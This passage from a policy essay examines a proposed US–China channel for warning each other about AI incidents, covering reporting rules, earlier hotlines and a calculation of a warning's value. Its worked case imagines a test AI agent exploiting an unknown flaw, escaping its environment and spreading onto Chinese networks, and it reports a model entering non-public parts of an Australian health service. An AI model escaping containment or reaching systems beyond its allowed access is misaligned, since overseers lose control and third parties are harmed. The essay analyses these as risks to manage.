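The wording might not cover ordinary mistakes by military AI either. Wang recounts a CNN report that American special operations analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst rejected the finding. Wang suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, although the two governments had been quietly discussing an emergency line since the spring.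 Because the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control, American officials might not have considered its error an incident "involving its models". Reporting it would also have meant admitting that they had nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the receiver should do. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department formally handles AI, but the trade negotiators have led the talks. In the US, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies split responsibility for AI, according to the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026).

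Yuyuan Tantian reports that negotiators ran short of time in September and planned to work on the details in November. Xinhua's English account of the November summit in Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel.

### The steps of an alert

An alert would begin when someone notices an AI system doing something dangerous. The developer usually has the best records but may not look at them in time. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) notes that some of the AI security breaches since July came to light only months later. The victim may therefore notice first, without understanding what is happening.

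The developer then has to tell its own government. American companies report such incidents largely by choice, as Al-Sayed points out. They have good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and public blame of the kind Bessent directed at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. California requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But those reports go to state or local authorities, who can't speak for the United States. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China before Washington does. California could test reporting rules, but a warning about a possible attack has to come from the government that controls the armed forces.

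China sets shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. But these rules were designed for companies that have an incident on their own networks, and may not cover a laboratory whose model has broken into someone else's.

Next, officials have to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. If they set the threshold too low, the other country will receive so many notices that its staff may stop reading them carefully, but if they set it too high, they will still be gathering proof when a warning would be most useful. Intelligence agencies may object because a good warning would describe the software flaw the model exploited, which an agency might want to keep secret for its own hacking. The warning would also reveal that a leading laboratory had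 lost control of its system.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents that would avoid part of this delay. AsiaOne reports that a government could use it to say that strange behaviour by one of its AI systems was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still looking into it. The last message matters most because officials could send it before they understood what had happened.

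The receiver then has to check that the message is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice, and a model that can break into a company could perhaps tamper with ordinary email. The two governments would need a line separate from the internet, and they would have to exchange codes in advance. Washington and Moscow solved this problem in 1963 by having each government prepare the code tapes for its own messages and deliver them through its embassy. Codes prove who sent a message, but not that its contents are true.

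Finally, the receiver should confirm at once that the message has arrived, pass it to the people defending the networks, and ask questions. A warning does no good if an official in Beijing files it for the morning meeting. In January 1995 Russian radar crews briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

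### What earlier lines achieved

Governments have had more than sixty years of practice with lines like this, with mixed results.

| Line | Opened | Notable test | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | August 1963 | Arab–Israeli war, June 1967 | The leaders exchanged about 20 messages |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow | 1988, under a 1987 agreement | Russia's launch of a new missile at Ukraine, November 2024 | Moscow gave Washington brief notice |
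| US–Russian line for cyber incidents | 2013 | American warning about election interference, October 2016 | Moscow confirmed receipt, then denied the accusation after the election |
| US–China cybercrime hotline | 2016, under the 2015 hacking agreement | No publicly known use in a crisis | Unknown |
| US–China defence telephone link | 2008 | Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | China's defence minister declined a call |

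The United States and the Soviet Union set up the 1963 hotline because of the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The line carried typed text, so translators had exact wording to work from and leaders had time to think before they replied. Operators tested it every hour so they would notice quickly if it broke.

The closest precedent for an AI warning is the use of the US–Soviet hotline in June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy was sending aircraft to help. Soviet forces nearby might have thought the aircraft were joining the war, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain the flight to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Soviet forces could also watch whether the aircraft did what Johnson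 had said. A Chinese official would find it much harder to confirm an American explanation of an AI system's behaviour by watching the system.

Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work around the clock and exchange short, routine notices in a standard format, mostly about missiles and arms control. Because they use the system regularly, an urgent message arrives on working equipment and in a form they already know. Al-Sayed thinks a similar format could make governments settle technical and organisational questions about AI that they have so far avoided. But the centres report on weapons that governments own and understand, whereas an AI alert would depend on what a private company had noticed and was willing to disclose.

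The American and Chinese armed forces, by contrast, have a working telephone line, but calls have gone unanswered in crises. American officials struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, and again after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Beijing has also cut military contacts to show anger, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

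A hotline also doesn't help if the country that has the accident doesn't use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan, killing nobody. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later.

Hotlines have worked best when they carried written messages, staff used them routinely, and the recipient could act on a message. For a hotline to Beijing, the last condition is probably the hardest. China's leaders would have to authorise a duty officer in advance to confirm a warning, ask technical questions and alert network defenders before senior officials had agreed on a political response. They might accept this more readily for a technical channel than for a military one, because the officer would be discussing server addresses and wouldn't have to explain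 China's intentions.

### A worked case

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent on a Friday night. The agent finds a flaw in widely used server software, escapes its test environment and starts copying itself to other computers. Within six hours, it has reached several Chinese hosting companies and the office network of a regional power company. Chinese investigators find that it is using a previously unknown flaw and receiving data from servers in the United States.

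A skilled attack by the American government would look much the same. Chinese leaders could disconnect the affected networks, hack the American servers, put their forces on alert or ask Washington what is happening. Their own software may make it harder for them to stay calm. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

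If no message arrives, advisers have to plan for an attack, since they could lose the power grid by waiting. They order the army's hackers to disable the American servers. The cloud company that owns the servers also serves hospitals, so American officials see a Chinese attack on American hospitals. The laboratory may still be investigating, and the officials may sincerely deny that anything from their side started the trouble.

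The same night could go differently if Washington sent Beijing a message. The laboratory calls Washington after seven hours, and an hour later Washington warns Beijing that an experimental agent has escaped and that nobody ordered it to attack. The warning includes the addresses of the servers, the traces the agent leaves and a way to close the flaw. Chinese engineers block the addresses, and the agent stops spreading. China's leaders may keep the power company's network disconnected and raise their alert level a little, but they have a reason to postpone retaliation until morning.

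Chinese officials might not believe the message, however. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an accident. The official who sent the warning might also be sincere but mistaken, because spies don't normally tell hotline staff about secret operations. Beijing would be especially doubtful if the agent appeared during a crisis over Taiwan. It might even suspect that the suggested repair was a second attack.

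A simple calculation shows how much a warning would help Beijing tell an accident from an attack. Suppose there are 100 incidents like this one, half of them accidents and half deliberate attacks. If the American government sends a warning in 80% of the accidents and falsely reports an accident in 20% of the attacks, Beijing receives 40 true warnings and 10 false ones. The chance that an incident is an attack is then 20% (10 in 50) after a warning and 80% (40 in 50) after silence. The figures below are invented, but they show how the result depends on how both companies and governments behave.

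| Situation | Warning sent after an accident | False warning sent after an attack | Chance of attack if a warning arrives | Chance of attack if none arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies report quickly and lying is costly | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Companies report slowly | 30% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Lying is easy | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows a danger in having a channel at all. Once Beijing expects a warning after every accident, it will treat silence as a sign of attack, even if a laboratory manager just hasn't reported the accident to Washington yet. Each government would therefore need to know how reliably the other's companies report accidents.

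The last row shows why a bare statement that "this was an accident" is weak evidence. A warning is more credible if it includes information that would ruin a real attack, such as how to find the agent and shut it down, because an attacker would be reluctant to reveal it. But laboratories and intelligence agencies also want to keep these details secret. Officials could agree in advance which of them a warning must contain, so that they don't have to argue about it during an incident.

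In the most dangerous cases, even a good warning would probably arrive too late, because it would have to pass from a company through two governments. The experts in AsiaOne's report warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was behind an AI system that interfered with its nuclear command network. Al-Sayed adds that the 2022 US nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which might include cyberattacks. The two governments would therefore need rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure. This rule couldn't stop an escaped agent, but it would give Beijing some reason to suspect an accident.

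### Habits of contact and false reassurance

Supporters of the channel argue that its main value is in everyday use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Calls between the two countries' militaries are an example of what such a habit can do. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li, who had dealt with Milley before, took the calls. An AI channel could build similar familiarity between engineers and duty officers, who usually stay in their jobs when presidents change.

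It could also start with very little trust. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that a notification mechanism would set a precedent for other countries. Those countries have reason to want one, since OpenAI has disclosed that a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

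The objection is that the channel would reassure people without restraining AI development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It would not slow AI development in either country, and it has no enforcement or verification, so a laboratory could keep running the same risky tests. Worse, politicians could cite the channel as proof that they had dealt with the danger, and a company might take more risks if it expected diplomats to explain away the results.

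Al-Sayed goes further and argues that a copy of the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them responsible for failures. The calculation above supports the concern about reporting, because a channel loses most of its value when companies report slowly. But "pointless" is too strong, since some companies report voluntarily, and warnings that reached Beijing after only half of all accidents would still be useful if false warnings were rare.

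A channel would not impose restraint, which is a good reason to want more than a channel but not much of a reason to reject one. A more immediate problem for the argument about habits is that the two governments have to use the line before they can form a habit. They could begin with a weekly test message and an exercise twice a year, in which officials on both sides handle an invented incident from the first company report to the final reply. Because the incident would be invented, the exercise would reveal no real weakness, but it would quickly show whether anyone in Beijing has permission to answer. Washington could prepare by requiring frontier developers to report a dangerous escape to the federal government within hours.
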